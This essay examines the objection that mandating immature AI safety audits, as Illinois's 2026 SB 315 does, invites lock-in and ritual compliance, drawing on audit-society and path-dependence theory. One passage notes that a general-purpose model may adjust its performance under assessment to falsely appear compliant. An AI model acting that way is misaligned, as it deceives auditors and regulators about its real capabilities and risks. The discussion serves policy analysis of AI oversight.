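# The lock-in and checkbox-compliance objection to mandating immature AI audits

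## What the objection claims and who makes it

The lock-in and checkbox-compliance objection is an argument against laws that require AI companies to undergo safety audits before auditors have settled how to carry them out. Its proponents argue that a law passed now would keep provisional methods in use after better ones arrive (lock-in). They also argue that companies and auditors would produce the required documents and signatures while learning little about how dangerous the AI systems are (ritual verification, or checkbox compliance).

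This became a practical dispute in Illinois in 2026. Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) on 6 July. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) notes that California and New York had already imposed transparency and safety duties on large AI developers. Illinois was the first state to require a yearly independent audit. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the audit duty begins a year later.

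### Auditing a company and testing a model

In an audit, an outside party examines whether an organisation or system meets stated criteria and reports a conclusion. In the most familiar kind, an accounting firm checks a company's books against accounting rules and publishes an opinion that investors can use without seeing the books. An audit mandate is a legal duty to be audited.

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which proposes auditing these companies, defines frontier systems as those no more than a year behind the best available, so the threshold moves as the technology advances.

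Testing a model means giving it tasks and scoring what it does. Testers might check whether it can help a novice build a biological weapon, or try to persuade it to ignore its safeguards. The result describes one system under certain conditions on a certain date. An auditor of the company's risk management instead examines the written safety policy, the records, computer security, and how managers decide on a release. Suppose a developer's policy requires a weapons-capability test before every launch and a senior officer's approval of the result. An auditor can establish that the test took place in time and that the officer signed, but may have no way to determine whether the test would have caught a dangerous model.

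Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover the whole company, because harm can come from a model that is never released or from one that is stolen. The Illinois law also focuses on the company. The law firm Cooley (2026) describes it as a move from requiring developers to document how they manage risk to requiring them to demonstrate that their processes operate as intended. But a company-level audit still relies on the model tests within those processes. If the tests measure the wrong thing, even a careful audit can give the public false assurance, meaning confidence that the facts do not support.

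Hardly anyone in the debate claims that AI audit methods are mature; the dispute is over what lawmakers should do about it. A method is immature if competent practitioners do not yet agree on it, or if nobody yet knows whether its results reflect the actual risk. Brundage and colleagues concede that frontier AI has no universally accepted or sufficiently detailed audit criteria. They propose four levels of assurance and say that the upper two are not yet feasible, including the one at which an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company. *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), an explainer from the Center for Democracy and Technology, calls it "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) adds a problem specific to this technology, which is that a general-purpose model may adjust its performance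 under assessment and falsely appear to meet the requirements.

### The objectors in Illinois

An early complaint concerned auditors' credentials. In committee on 13 May 2026, the Senate Republican leader, John Curran, said he saw nothing in the bill that "would prohibit my next-door neighbor from being a third-party auditor" (Schweikert, 2026, *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances*). Legislators could address this by changing the bill's wording. Amendments the following week specified who may perform an audit and what it should include, and moved the deadline from 2027 to 2028.

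TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, kept up its opposition after those changes. Its representative Ninia Linero told the committee on 20 May that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" about safety without national standards or certifications to guide them. That problem is harder to fix by amendment, because requiring auditors to be competent does not create the professional knowledge they need. Two days later, the Consumer Technology Association (CTA, 2026) similarly argued that there were too few qualified auditors and no consensus on the standards they should follow. It asked Illinois to wait for results from California and New York, but those states' laws contain no comparable audit duty, so their results would provide little evidence about whether audits work.

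NetChoice, a trade association for internet businesses, stated the objection most sharply. In its testimony of 26 May, *Illinois SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act Opposition Testimony*, Bos (2026) argued that companies could not comply with the bill. It required auditors to follow generally accepted auditing standards, but Bos said none existed for frontier model safety. Companies would have to find auditors who did not exist, for "undefined audits against non-existent standards", or face penalties of up to $3 million. The bill also barred developers from releasing a model that posed an "unreasonable" catastrophic risk, but did not specify whether a chance of 0.1% or 0.01% was reasonable. Bos argued that because an auditor cannot certify compliance with an undefined limit, the audit "becomes theater", an appearance of accountability with no real ability to assess anything.

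A week later NetChoice asked the governor for a veto. Bos (2026), in *Illinois SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act Veto Request*, repeated the impossibility argument almost word for word but left out the passage about theater. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) followed on 5 June with a milder letter, *SB 315- Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (Veto Request)* (2026). CCIA warned that without a trusted framework the audits risked "becoming process for process's sake", and it expected inconsistent evaluations and heavy compliance work with no matching public benefit.

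These arguments persuaded few legislators. The Senate passed the bill 52–5 and the House 110–0, and OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies that would have to buy the audits, supported it. Schweikert (2026), in *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*, reported that the House sponsor, Daniel Didech, said small specialist firms and the large international accounting firms were already capable of doing the audits. His reply answers the claim that no auditors exist, but not the claim that even able auditors lack a test that tracks the danger.

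NetChoice and CCIA argue in their letters that the mandated audits are impossible and would be an empty ritual. They say almost nothing about lock-in. NetChoice's main complaint, made by Bos, was that the bill defined no methodology. A statute that prescribes no method cannot lock one in by its wording, though practice may do so later. Answering the complaint with a detailed official standard for what auditors must check would raise the risk of lock-in.

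### The alternative of a study first

CCIA asked Illinois to settle four questions before requiring audits: whether credible auditors exist, what standards they would apply, how the state would keep them consistent and accountable, and whether it needs to license them. It cited recent laws in Virginia and Connecticut as models. In its testimony, NetChoice proposed a similar fallback, an independent study with any audit duty postponed until the study was complete and the groundwork laid.

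Virginia General Assembly's *Chapter 426* shows what such a study involves. CCIA's letter credits the work to a "Department of Innovation and Technology", but the Act assigns it to the Joint Commission on Technology and Science. The commission must judge whether Virginia could feasibly build a framework for "independent verification organizations", outside bodies that would assess AI models and applications against standards for preventing injury and property damage. The Act lists six matters to consider:

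- the nature and size of the risks from AI deployed in the state
- whether measurable indicators of risk are available
- existing standards for reducing those risks
- current methods for judging whether the safeguards work
- practice in other states
- the cost to the state

The commission examines licensing only if it first recommends a framework. The Act set a deadline of 1 November 2026 for the commission's report.

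The second and fourth items are central to the ritual argument because they concern whether anyone can measure what an audit is meant to find out. None of the items, and none of CCIA's four questions, covers how the state would revise a framework once it had one. A legislature could learn from a study like this that usable methods exist and still write them into a statute that nobody updates. The scope also differs from that of Illinois, because Virginia's study covers all kinds of AI applications, not only the largest developers.

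A study does not necessarily slow things down, either. The Virginia General Assembly's *Senate Bill No. 384* (2026) began in January as a proposal to add independent verification organisations to the state's code, and legislators turned it into a study before passing it. Fathom (2026), an organisation that promotes independent verification, still applauded the result and called Virginia the first state to advance the idea through legislation. CCIA cited the same Act as a reason for Illinois to hold back.

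### Who warns of lock-in

In the Illinois debate, Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, raised the lock-in concern while calling SB 315 a positive development and a low baseline. According to Schweikert, he wondered whether such laws would lead to stronger governance or let "relatively modest baseline accountability standards" get "locked in as the long-term norm". Iwry is worried less about audit technique than about legislators' ambition, since they may pass a weak rule and consider the job done.

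The technical version of the objection appears in work by people who want more auditing. Brundage and colleagues write that standardization "should not lock in immature practices", for two reasons. The first is Goodhart's law: once a measure becomes a target, people work to improve the measure and neglect what it stood for. The second is that standards update over years, while AI capabilities change within months. The researchers warn that rigid standards can turn into box-ticking that misses actual risks, but also that loose standards let companies shop for a favorable opinion and let auditors cut corners. They propose keeping the goals of an audit fixed and letting the practices change, under an oversight body that inspects the auditors.

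Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2024) make the objection more strongly in *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards*. They call the current way of making audit standards "actively harmful" and expect a standard written today to be inadequate within a year. Their example is ChatGPT, which in less than a year moved to a new underlying model and then gained the ability to read and generate images. An audit standard fitted to the original product would have missed most of the product users had by the end of 2023. In the same period, programmers built AutoGPT, which chained calls to a language model to carry out multi-step plans, a use that no earlier audit of the model had tested for.

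The paper also explains how a fixed requirement can do harm while it is in force. If a rule sets a maximum score on some scale of risk, and safety costs money, developers have reason to reduce risk only until they score just under the maximum. If the contents of a test become public, they can end up in the training data for the next model, which is then in effect trained on the test. Detailed rules also encourage companies to adopt whichever practice the rule names and have the auditor record it, which makes the audit a routine. And where no standing body is in charge, nobody has the authority to retire an obsolete requirement. Manheim and colleagues therefore argue for a permanent board to write and revise audit standards, rather than for fewer audits.

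These writers agree with the critics about the problem but disagree about what to do. To conclude that legislators should wait, a critic must also claim that no workable law could include the revision mechanisms the two papers describe.

### The argument in steps

None of these statements sets the objection out in full, but together they supply its parts. The lock-in argument runs:

1. The methods for auditing a frontier AI developer are provisional, and better ones will come.
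2. A mandate fixes the methods of its day, through the text of the law or through the standards, contracts and training that grow up around it.
3. Revision is slow compared with the pace of AI.
4. In the meantime the mandated method keeps better ones out, because developers pay for the audit that the law accepts.

Critics conclude that the public gets worse audits than it would have if lawmakers had waited. Social scientists use the term "path dependence" for processes like this, in which early choices make later ones easier or harder.

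The ritual argument, whose pattern the accounting scholar Michael Power described in other fields in the 1990s, starts elsewhere:

1. Auditors lack a test whose result tracks the danger.
2. They therefore check what they can check, such as documents, approvals and procedures.
3. Developers learn what auditors check and put their effort there.
4. The favourable report that follows gives regulators and the public false assurance.

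The stronger conclusion here is that an audit of this kind could be worse than no audit if it reassures people who would otherwise have stayed wary.

Most of these premises are empirical, but they rest on different kinds of evidence. The first two currently have good support, much of it from advocates of auditing. Whether a mandate fixes a method depends partly on the wording of the statute, which a reader can check, and partly on how the audit trade behaves afterwards. The slowness of revision can be measured as revision lag, the time between when people know a mandated method is inadequate and when it is replaced. On the pace of AI, Scott Wisor of Secure AI, a nonprofit that backed SB 315, told legislators that model capabilities double every four months. At that rate, capabilities would double three times between yearly audits.

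In the ritual argument, auditors who lack a good test check paperwork instead. That step is close to a matter of logic, though an auditor can decline to give an opinion. The argument also depends on how developers respond and whether readers trust the report, which are questions about behaviour. A report that states plainly what the auditor could not examine may not mislead anyone.

The lock-in conclusion also depends on an assumption missing from its four steps, that good methods would develop at least as fast without a mandate as with one. Brundage and colleagues think demand for audits helps the supply of auditors grow. If a legal duty is what creates that demand, waiting could prolong the immaturity that critics complain of. But they add that demand far beyond what auditors can deliver encourages corner-cutting.

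The lock-in and checkbox-compliance arguments can each hold without the other. A board could rewrite its audit checklist every six months, with each edition asking for a new set of documents that have no bearing on whether a model is dangerous. Those audits would be empty even though the rules kept changing. A law could also require a sound test of whether a model can assist a cyberattack, and still require that test five years later, when a much better one exists. That is lock-in, but the old test may still catch some dangerous models. Faster revision would help only in the second case. The two problems can also make each other worse, because a test that stays the same for years gives companies time to learn how to pass it.

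NetChoice's testimony claims both that companies cannot comply and that they will comply only on paper, and the two claims fit badly together. If no company can obtain a valid audit, there are no favourable reports to falsely reassure anyone, and the harm is legal jeopardy for the companies. If paperwork is enough to satisfy the law, companies can comply, perhaps cheaply, and face less risk of penalties, so the harm falls on the public. The first problem could cause the second if companies and auditors, faced with a demand that nobody can meet, settle on something that looks like meeting it. But that works only if the enforcer accepts the substitute. In Illinois, only the attorney general can seek the civil penalties, so whether the harm falls on companies or the public depends on whether the attorney general accepts hollow audits.

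## Why audits can turn into ritual

The claim that auditors without a good test fall back on paperwork comes from a theory that sociologists and accounting scholars developed by studying schools, hospitals and companies. Its best-known statement is Michael Power's *The Audit Society: Rituals of Verification* (1997). Since the early 1980s, auditing in Britain and North America had spread from company accounts to medicine, teaching, technology and the environment. Power, of the London School of Economics, asked why societies invested so heavily in checking and how this affected the organisations they checked.

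### From accountability to paperwork

Power's explanation begins with British politics in the 1980s. Governments gave public bodies more freedom to run themselves but still wanted central control. Auditing seemed to offer both, because ministers could leave managers alone and send in someone independent to check. But he argued that the new demands fit poorly with what auditors could do.

Company auditing already had this problem. Many people who rely on a company's accounts expect the auditor to detect fraud or warn of a collapse, but auditors promise much less. Accountants call this difference the expectations gap. In a 1994 essay, which Maltby (2007) criticises almost line by line in *There is no such thing as audit society*, Power argued that the gap suits both auditors and regulators. High expectations support high fees, and regulators can point to a level of assurance that nobody has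 really provided, so neither group gains much by correcting the public.

An auditor needs something to examine, but much of what a teacher or a nurse does leaves no record that an outsider could use. The organisation under audit therefore has to produce one, with measurable objectives, forms and signatures, and reorganise some of its work to do so. *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society* (Power, 2019) gives the example of British universities, which already reported on the quality of their research and teaching when they also had to start reporting on the social and economic impact of their research. A university in that position must decide what counts as impact and get its academics to collect evidence of it before an assessor arrives.

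Even with good records, an auditor cannot check everything. A large company makes millions of transactions, so its auditors examine a sample and spend much of their effort on the company's own controls for catching errors. This makes sense when the controls are known to work. For example, a firm that compares its ledger with its bank statements every month will find most mistakes in its cash balance. Relying on controls makes much less sense when nobody knows what they achieve. An auditor learns very little about a hospital's surgeons by confirming that the hospital has a complaints procedure.

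Finally, outsiders can hardly judge the quality of an audit. If a company stays solvent after a favourable opinion, its auditor may have checked carefully or may have been lucky. If the company collapses, the auditor can reply that predicting collapses was never part of the job. Power wrote in 1994 that "audit success or failure is never a public fact". If he was right, a poor method can survive for a long time, because no feedback exposes it and the usual response to a scandal is more auditing. But "never" is too strong. Maltby's counterexample is Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that broke up after it failed to detect the fraud at the energy company Enron.

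In an article for The Independent, published on the same day as his pamphlet *The Audit Explosion*, Power still argued that audits, "often very demanding ones", were needed because business and the public sector otherwise tend towards fraud and waste. He objected that Britain had extended a narrow kind of audit too far and let it displace other kinds of accountability, especially local and face-to-face ones. Critics who cite him to oppose all compulsory audits of AI companies go further than he did.

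### Decoupling and colonisation

Power describes two ways in which an audit can fail the organisation it is supposed to improve. In decoupling, the organisation keeps the audit apart from its real work. A compliance department supplies the auditors' documents and answers their findings, while everyone else carries on as before. In colonisation, the audit distorts the work itself, because staff concentrate on what auditors can record and neglect the rest.

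Either decoupling or colonisation could happen at an AI developer. In a decoupled company, a policy team might assemble the audit file after executives have fixed the launch date, and nothing in the file could change that date. In a colonised company, safety researchers might replace open-ended searches for unknown dangers with reruns of standard tests, because only the tests produce results that fit the auditor's form. Decoupling wastes money and may mislead readers of the report, but the research goes on. Colonisation damages the research itself, so it could make an audit worse than no audit even if no outsider ever read the report. False assurance, by contrast, does harm only when outsiders rely on the report.

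The idea of decoupling is about twenty years older than Power's book. *Means versus ends in opaque institutional fields* (Wijen, 2014) traces this line of research to a 1977 article by the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan. They asked why organisations adopt so many of the same departments and procedures, whether or not these help with the work. They answered that approved structures make an organisation look legitimate, which helps it attract money and support and deflect blame. A safety department, for example, makes a factory look responsible and protects it from looking negligent when somebody is hurt, whatever the department does.

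Approved procedures often get in the way of the work, however, because general rules suit particular cases badly. Meyer and Rowan argued that organisations cope by keeping the formal structure and loosening its connection to daily work. Managers leave matters to professionals, keep goals vague and avoid collecting data on results. In their examples, hospitals try to ignore information on cure rates, and schools play down measures of achievement.

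Organisations try to limit inspection or turn it into a ceremony, because a close look would reveal the gap. Meyer and Rowan added that outsiders such as accrediting agencies, boards of trustees and government departments often accept credentials at face value, because doing so is more stable and certain than inspecting. The Illinois attorney general could accept a hollow audit in the same way. Meyer and Rowan took no position on whether loosely connected organisations do harm overall. They thought such organisations might even prove more effective in the long run, because their members act in good faith.

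### A policy that fails and a policy nobody follows

Most later research treated decoupling as a gap between an organisation's policy and what its staff do. Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, argue that this focus hides a more common and more consequential gap between means and ends. As outside pressure for accountability grows, organisations increasingly do what their policies require, but the policies may still fail to achieve their purpose.

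An AI developer's safety framework, the document that sets out which dangers the company will test for and how it will respond, can fail in either way. The earlier example of a developer that requires a weapons test before every release applies here too.

- **Policy-practice decoupling:** a competitor launches a new product, and the company hurries out an updated model without running the test.
- **Means-ends decoupling:** the company runs the test every time, files the results and obtains the right signatures. But the test is a set of written biology questions, and the scores reveal little about whether the model could guide a novice through laboratory work.

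An auditor who checks the records will catch only skipped tests. Auditing can therefore bring practice into line with policy while leaving the more dangerous problem unfixed, even though an independent auditor has signed off.

Bromley and Powell expect that when organisations monitor activities whose link to the goal is unclear, their internal structures become more complicated, the organisations reform themselves endlessly, and they often divert resources from their main purpose. Updating audit standards more often may therefore not stop audits from turning into ritual, because frequent revision may itself be a sign of not knowing what works.

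Wijen goes further, arguing that closing the gap between rules and practice can widen the gap between practice and goals. He writes about voluntary sustainability standards, such as the labels on certified timber, fish and coffee. He calls this an opaque field because outsiders struggle to see what producers do, connect it with social and environmental outcomes, and measure those outcomes. Because producers could easily cheat, standard-setters make the rules concrete and uniform, attach strong incentives and circulate examples of best practice. Producers then comply in earnest, but uniform rules deal poorly with problems that have many interacting causes and vary from place to place, and they leave producers little room for judgement.

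Wijen's argument is conceptual, and the evidence he cites on the standards' effects is mixed. Some researchers found benefits, some found modest ones, and others found none or even a negative relationship. He thinks standard-setters can reduce the trade-off by designing the main rules with the whole system in mind, encouraging companies to adopt the goals as their own, and writing separate standards for special circumstances. He does not think they can remove it in a highly opaque field.

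### The critics and Power's replies

Christopher Humphrey and David Owen published a critical but constructive review of *The Audit Society* in 2000. They debated what caused the rise of auditing, what counts as an audit, what makes something auditable, and how auditing relates to performance measurement. The definition of an audit matters because if a league table of schools counts as one, any harm that league tables do becomes evidence against audits.

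Maltby pressed this point harder. Power had written that the operational details of different audits matter less than how people use the idea of auditing. She objected that this let him avoid showing that medical, forensic and quality audits have the same faults. Her criticism also applies to AI, because we can learn about frontier AI audits from teaching inspections only to the extent that the two work alike.

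She also thought Power had compressed the history of auditing. Officials were auditing the English Exchequer in the twelfth century, long before there were modern companies for the public sector to copy. In the cotton town of Oldham in the mid-nineteenth century, companies with many small shareholders used some of them as amateur auditors and published the audited accounts in local newspapers, which gave small investors information they could use. By the end of the century large investors had bought the small ones out, and they preferred financial controls and inside knowledge.

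Maltby complained that Power's account leaves out the investors, employees and creditors who would gain from an audit that worked. Charities and trade unions regularly demand environmental and social audits, and companies regularly resist them, which would be odd if everyone knew the audits were harmless. Audits can also produce unwelcome findings for the companies that pay for them. She cites a 1997 report by the accounting firm Ernst & Young that disclosed lethal dangers to workers making Nike products in Vietnam.

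Her most damaging charge is that the evidence for Power's thesis is weak. In 2003 Power described the empirical task as a search for the negative consequences of auditing, and admitted that the evidence of them was growing but incomplete. A team led by Christopher Hood studied public management in eight countries and found that the role of audit had declined rather than grown dramatically. The team said the thesis looked like "a textbook case of selection on the dependent variable", which means choosing cases because they show the expected result. That mistake is easy to make here, because anyone who studies only failed audits will conclude that audits fail. Maltby's paper is a polemic with no new data. It ends by attributing the thesis's popularity to professionals' anger at being made accountable, but their complaints could be right even if they are angry for that reason.

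Power returned to the thesis several times, beginning with the essay *Second Thoughts* in 2000. In *Twenty-five years of the audit society*, Power (2024) discusses three weaknesses that critics had found: a narrow focus on Britain, the selection of cases, and the lack of a mechanism to explain why auditing persists when so many people dislike it. He offers a model of the audit trail in response.

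An audit trail is the chain of records that connects a figure in a final report to the events behind it. In Power's 2019 version of the model, staff first create what he calls primary traces, such as checklist entries, questionnaire answers and log records, which are simple and standardised enough to combine. The organisation then adds them up into an account of its performance, which someone may turn into a score or a ranking. By producing these records day after day, people come to treat the resulting figures as facts about performance, although they know how much the records leave out, and they become disposed to produce more records. This draws in critics too, such as university staff who think rankings are crude but still have to supply the data, and who watch the results and sometimes take pride in them.

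This is a plausible account of how auditing survives criticism, and it does not assume that anyone is cynical. It is a weaker answer to the charge about selected cases, because a process that reproduces itself could still produce accurate figures. Power now denies that the process is inherently harmful. Recording a value such as sustainability can lead an organisation to consider it when it would otherwise be ignored, so he asks readers to weigh the risks of such accounting against the benefits. For instance, if an AI developer had to report its number of unresolved safety problems every quarter, executives might ask why the number was rising.

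### Does the theory depend on immature methods?

Power's theory supports critics of the Illinois law less than it first appears to. His main model is the financial audit, one of the oldest and most standardised kinds, with agreed rules and an organised profession. If even that audit is partly ritual, settled methods do not prevent ritual. The pressures he describes continue after a method matures. The public still expects too much of audits, and accountants have not closed this expectations gap despite having had a long time to do so. Organisations still arrange their work to suit the auditor, and outsiders still cannot tell a careful audit from a lucky one.

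On its own, the theory counts as much against an audit law passed in 2035 as against one passed in 2028. A critic who wants legislators to wait must also argue that audits will become less likely to turn into ritual over time.

Wijen's account of opacity is the best support for that premise. A field is more opaque when people don't know whether an immature method's results track the risk. If researchers learned over the next few years which test results predict dangerous uses of a model, auditors could check something closely tied to the goal. An audit duty imposed then would be less likely to produce ritual than one imposed earlier.

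Delay might not bring such a discovery. Some subjects are opaque in themselves, for example because many causes interact or companies can hide what they do. Catastrophes are also rare, so researchers would have few outcomes to compare with test results however long they waited. Nor do fields always become clearer with age. Meyer and Rowan observed that American schools had moved from specific training, which officials judged by strict standards of efficiency, to loosely defined services, which they judged by certification. Waiting would help only if somebody used the time to find out what the tests measure.

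Wijen's trade-off also complicates the obvious fix for NetChoice's complaint about undefined audits, which is to give auditors a detailed, uniform list of checks. With such a list, companies would know how to comply and the state could more easily catch those that did not. But while nobody knows which checks matter, the list would also push every developer towards the same possibly useless practices.

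### Signs of ritual

The theory implies signs that an observer could look for in an audit regime of any age. Each sign also has an innocent explanation, which the observer would have to rule out first.

| What an observer would see | Failure it points to | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Test records do not match release dates or computer logs | Policy-practice decoupling | Careless record-keeping |
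| Organisations with favourable reports cause as much harm as those with poor ones | Means-ends decoupling | Too few cases to show a difference |
| Audit findings never change a decision | Decoupling of the audit from real work | The auditors found nothing serious |
| Staff abandon useful work that auditors cannot record | Colonisation | The work was less useful than it seemed |
| After a disaster, officials demand more documents and nobody asks whether the audit could have caught the problem | An audit whose effectiveness stays obscure | Missing documents really did contribute |

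A long run of favourable reports is weak evidence that audits have become ritual, because the organisations may all be sound. Better evidence comes from a measurement that neither the auditor nor the audited company controls, such as a back-check, in which someone independent repeats the auditor's measurement. A back-check can reveal that an auditor misreported a result, but showing whether an accurately reported result is related to the danger requires data on the harm itself. Hood's criticism also applies to anyone doing this work, so they need to count the audits that found a real hazard and led someone to fix it.

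## Why an early rule can be hard to replace

Economists developed the theory of lock-in to explain why people keep using a technology after a better one appears. Their standard example is the typewriter keyboard.

### The keyboard

In *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, the economic historian Paul David (1985) set out to explain why computer keyboards still had the QWERTY layout, named after the first letters of its top row. By his account, Christopher Sholes, a Milwaukee printer, had arrived at a similar layout by 1873 while trying to stop the metal arms of his typewriter from jamming. Later designs avoided the jamming, and some makers sold machines with a more sensible layout. At the start of the 1880s the United States had only about 5,000 QWERTY machines, so a change would have been cheap. Yet between 1895 and 1905 the main makers of rival machines began offering QWERTY too.

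David's explanation turns on touch typing, which appeared in the late 1880s and used the QWERTY layout from the start. He identifies three conditions that then fixed the layout in place:

- **Technical interrelatedness:** a machine is worth more to an employer if typists know its layout, and a layout is worth more to typists if employers own the machines.
- **Economies of scale:** as more people used QWERTY, the whole system became cheaper for the next user.
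- **Investment that is hard to reverse:** makers could cheaply rearrange the keys, but typists could not cheaply relearn them, so the makers adapted to the typists.

All three conditions could hold for audits. AI developers would organise their records around the questions auditors ask. Audit firms would train staff and write software for one method, and new firms would learn the method their clients already knew. They could all do this without thinking the method was the best available.

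### A worked example

The economist W. Brian Arthur turned the idea into a model in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983). The paper begins with an island where everybody gets a car at about the same time and may drive on either side of the road. Once one side gets far enough ahead by chance, the remaining drivers join it, whether or not it is the better side.

*Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) models people who arrive one at a time and choose between two technologies. Each person has a starting preference, and each technology becomes more valuable as more people adopt it. The paper shows that an economy can end up with an inefficient technology this way, and that ordinary taxes or subsidies may not easily dislodge it.

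Suppose the technologies are two ways of auditing an AI developer. Method A is worth 10 to an auditor, plus 1 for every auditor already using it. Method B is better but arrives later, and is worth 14 plus 1 for each of its own users. A newly qualified auditor compares them:

| Auditors already using A | Value of A to a newcomer | Value of B to a newcomer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 14 |
| 4 | 14 | 14 |
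| 5 | 15 | 14 |
| 50 | 60 | 14 |

With four auditors using A, the newcomer has no reason to prefer either method. With five, the newcomer chooses A, which makes A more attractive to the next person. But if all the auditors moved to B together, each would have as many colleagues as before and would gain 4. They stay with A because anyone who moves alone loses. (The example assumes that auditors continue to benefit as others join them. In Arthur's own model, each person's payoff is fixed at the moment of choice.)

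The example also shows why timing matters for anyone promoting B. When five auditors use A, a payment of slightly more than 1 persuades the next newcomer to choose B, and after one more newcomer, B needs almost no help. When fifty use A, the first payment has to exceed 46, the second 45, and so on, for a total of more than 1,000.

Arthur left the early lead to chance. The online appendix *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* treats that lead as a random walk, which moves one step up or down with each new user and stops for good when it reaches a limit on either side. Suppose half of the auditors think A is better by 4 and the other half think the same of B. Once either method leads by five users, everyone chooses it. If the two methods start level, each has a 50% chance of winning. If a law gives A a head start of three users, its chance rises to 80%.

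A law that accepts only method A has a stronger effect. A developer that bought an audit by method B would still have to pay for one by method A, so B's advantage of 4 would hardly matter to the buyer. Such a law would cause lock-in even if auditors gained nothing from using the same method.

### When lock-in is a mistake

An old method can stay in use for good reasons. The economists Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (1995), divide path dependence into three degrees. In the first, an early choice persists and does no harm. In the second, the choice turns out to be worse than an alternative, but nobody could have known that at the time. In the third, people fail to switch to a better alternative even though they knew about it, could have switched, and would have gained after paying the costs of switching. Liebowitz and Margolis regard only the third as a real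 inefficiency.

In the audit example, each auditor gains 4 if they all switch from A to B together. If retraining costs 5, the auditors are right to keep using A, although B is the better method. If retraining costs 1 and somebody can organise the switch, staying with A is a mistake.

Liebowitz and Margolis doubt that such mistakes last long in markets, because anyone who notices one can make money by correcting it. The owner of a better technology can subsidise its first users and recover the money from later ones. They also dispute the historical examples, including the common claim that the VHS videotape format beat a superior rival, Sony's Betamax. They say VHS cassettes were larger and could record for longer at the same picture quality. Sony had the American market almost to itself for nearly two years, but VHS outsold Betamax within months of going on sale there. They call the QWERTY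 story "highly problematic" as well. David had cited US Navy experiments in which retraining typists on a rival layout paid for itself within ten days of full-time work, but if that was true, employers were passing up an easy profit.

David replied in *Path Dependence and the Quest for Historical Economics* that path dependence is neither necessary nor sufficient for a market to fail. He was rejecting the idea that the theory depends on finding market failures, but his point also means that path dependence alone does not prove waste. A critic of audit mandates therefore needs to show more than that the first audit method will influence later ones.

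The economists' doubts about lock-in apply less well to a legal duty. In an encyclopedia entry, Margolis and Liebowitz (1998) wrote that claims of lock-in to inferior technologies had no empirical support in private markets, but that "in nonmarket contexts less is known". With safety audits, the developer pays, but most of the benefit of a better method goes to the public. The inventor of a better method therefore could not easily recover the cost of subsidising its first users.

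AI audits fall between the second and third degrees. Legislators cannot choose a method that nobody has invented yet, so starting with a crude one is not an avoidable mistake. But they already know that better methods are likely to come, because even supporters of auditing say so. If legislators could easily provide a way to replace the first method and fail to do so, the resulting lock-in would be avoidable by Liebowitz and Margolis's test.

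### Why institutions are slower to change

The political scientist Paul Pierson extended the theory to governments in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* (2000). He starts from four features that Arthur found in technologies prone to lock-in. These technologies are expensive to set up, people get better at using them with practice, they work better when others use them, and people choose what they expect others to choose. Following the economist Douglass North, Pierson argues that institutions have the same features. A new audit regime, for example, needs trained inspectors, reporting forms and court decisions about what the law means. Replacing the regime means paying for much of this again.

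He then argues that politics lacks some of the pressures that correct mistakes in markets. A company with a poor product loses customers to competitors, which a state's only AI audit scheme doesn't have. Political results are also harder to measure than profits, so officials may not notice that a policy is failing, or may blame the wrong part of it. Elected politicians have another reason to leave a policy alone, because they would face the difficulties of changing it now and a successor would get the credit.

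Laws are also difficult to change by design. Politicians who expect to lose power sometimes make their policies hard to undo, even though this limits their own ability to change them too. Supporters of an audit law might fear that a later, less sympathetic government would use a flexible rule to make the audit meaningless. Writing the method into the statute would protect against that, but it would slow honest improvements as well.

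Pierson also answers Liebowitz and Margolis, arguing that private investors cannot patent a public institution and collect the gains from improving it, as they can with a machine. He adds that unavoidable mistakes still matter for explaining how a society reached its present state. This second point is more useful to historians than to critics of a bill, because a legislator needs to know which mistakes can still be avoided.

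In a footnote, Pierson says that governments, unlike markets, can order everyone to switch at once, as the British government did when it moved the country to metric units. A regulator could likewise announce that from next January it would accept only audit method B. Every auditor would move, and none would lose colleagues by going first. Pierson warns against overstating this power, because the metric change was cheap and the main difficulty was getting everyone to act together. But an audit method used by a few developers and a small number of specialist firms may be a similar case. The state could then end the lock-in it created, if somebody had the authority and the motive to do so.

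### Where the law puts the method

How easily an audit method can be replaced depends partly on which legal document contains it. If the legislature writes the method into the statute, replacing it takes another Act. Legislators have to find time for that, and opponents of auditing may use the occasion to weaken or repeal the whole duty to audit.

A legislature can instead tell an agency to set the method by rule. The agency can act without a vote in the legislature and can hire people who understand the subject. For most US federal rules, the agency must still publish a proposal, invite comments and defend its final choice if somebody sues.

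The law can also refer to a standard written by an outside body, such as a professional association. A fixed reference names one edition, which companies must keep following even after the outside body replaces it. An updating reference requires whatever edition is current. US federal agencies that write a published standard into their rules must use fixed references, so even if a standards committee revises its standard quickly, the new edition isn't binding until the agency amends its rule.

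Updating references remove this delay but create another risk. They let a private committee change a legal duty without approval from an elected official, and if AI developers dominated the committee, they could weaken the audits they have to buy. One compromise is to let a new edition take effect automatically after a waiting period unless the regulator objects, so that a regulator's inaction doesn't block improvements.

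A legislature can also state what an audit must establish, without naming a method, and accept any method that a developer shows to be adequate. The phrase "generally accepted auditing standards", which NetChoice attacked in the Illinois bill, is similar. It specifies no edition, so its meaning can change with professional practice. Both approaches leave room for better methods, but companies unsure how to comply may copy the first audit that the authorities accept, and its method can become standard without appearing in any law.

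Mandated methods vary widely in how long they last. A European laboratory test for car emissions lasted about twenty years, while an American standard for auditing companies' internal controls lasted three. Delaying the start of an audit requirement gives people more time to prepare the first method, but it doesn't help them replace it later.

### Has American rulemaking ossified?

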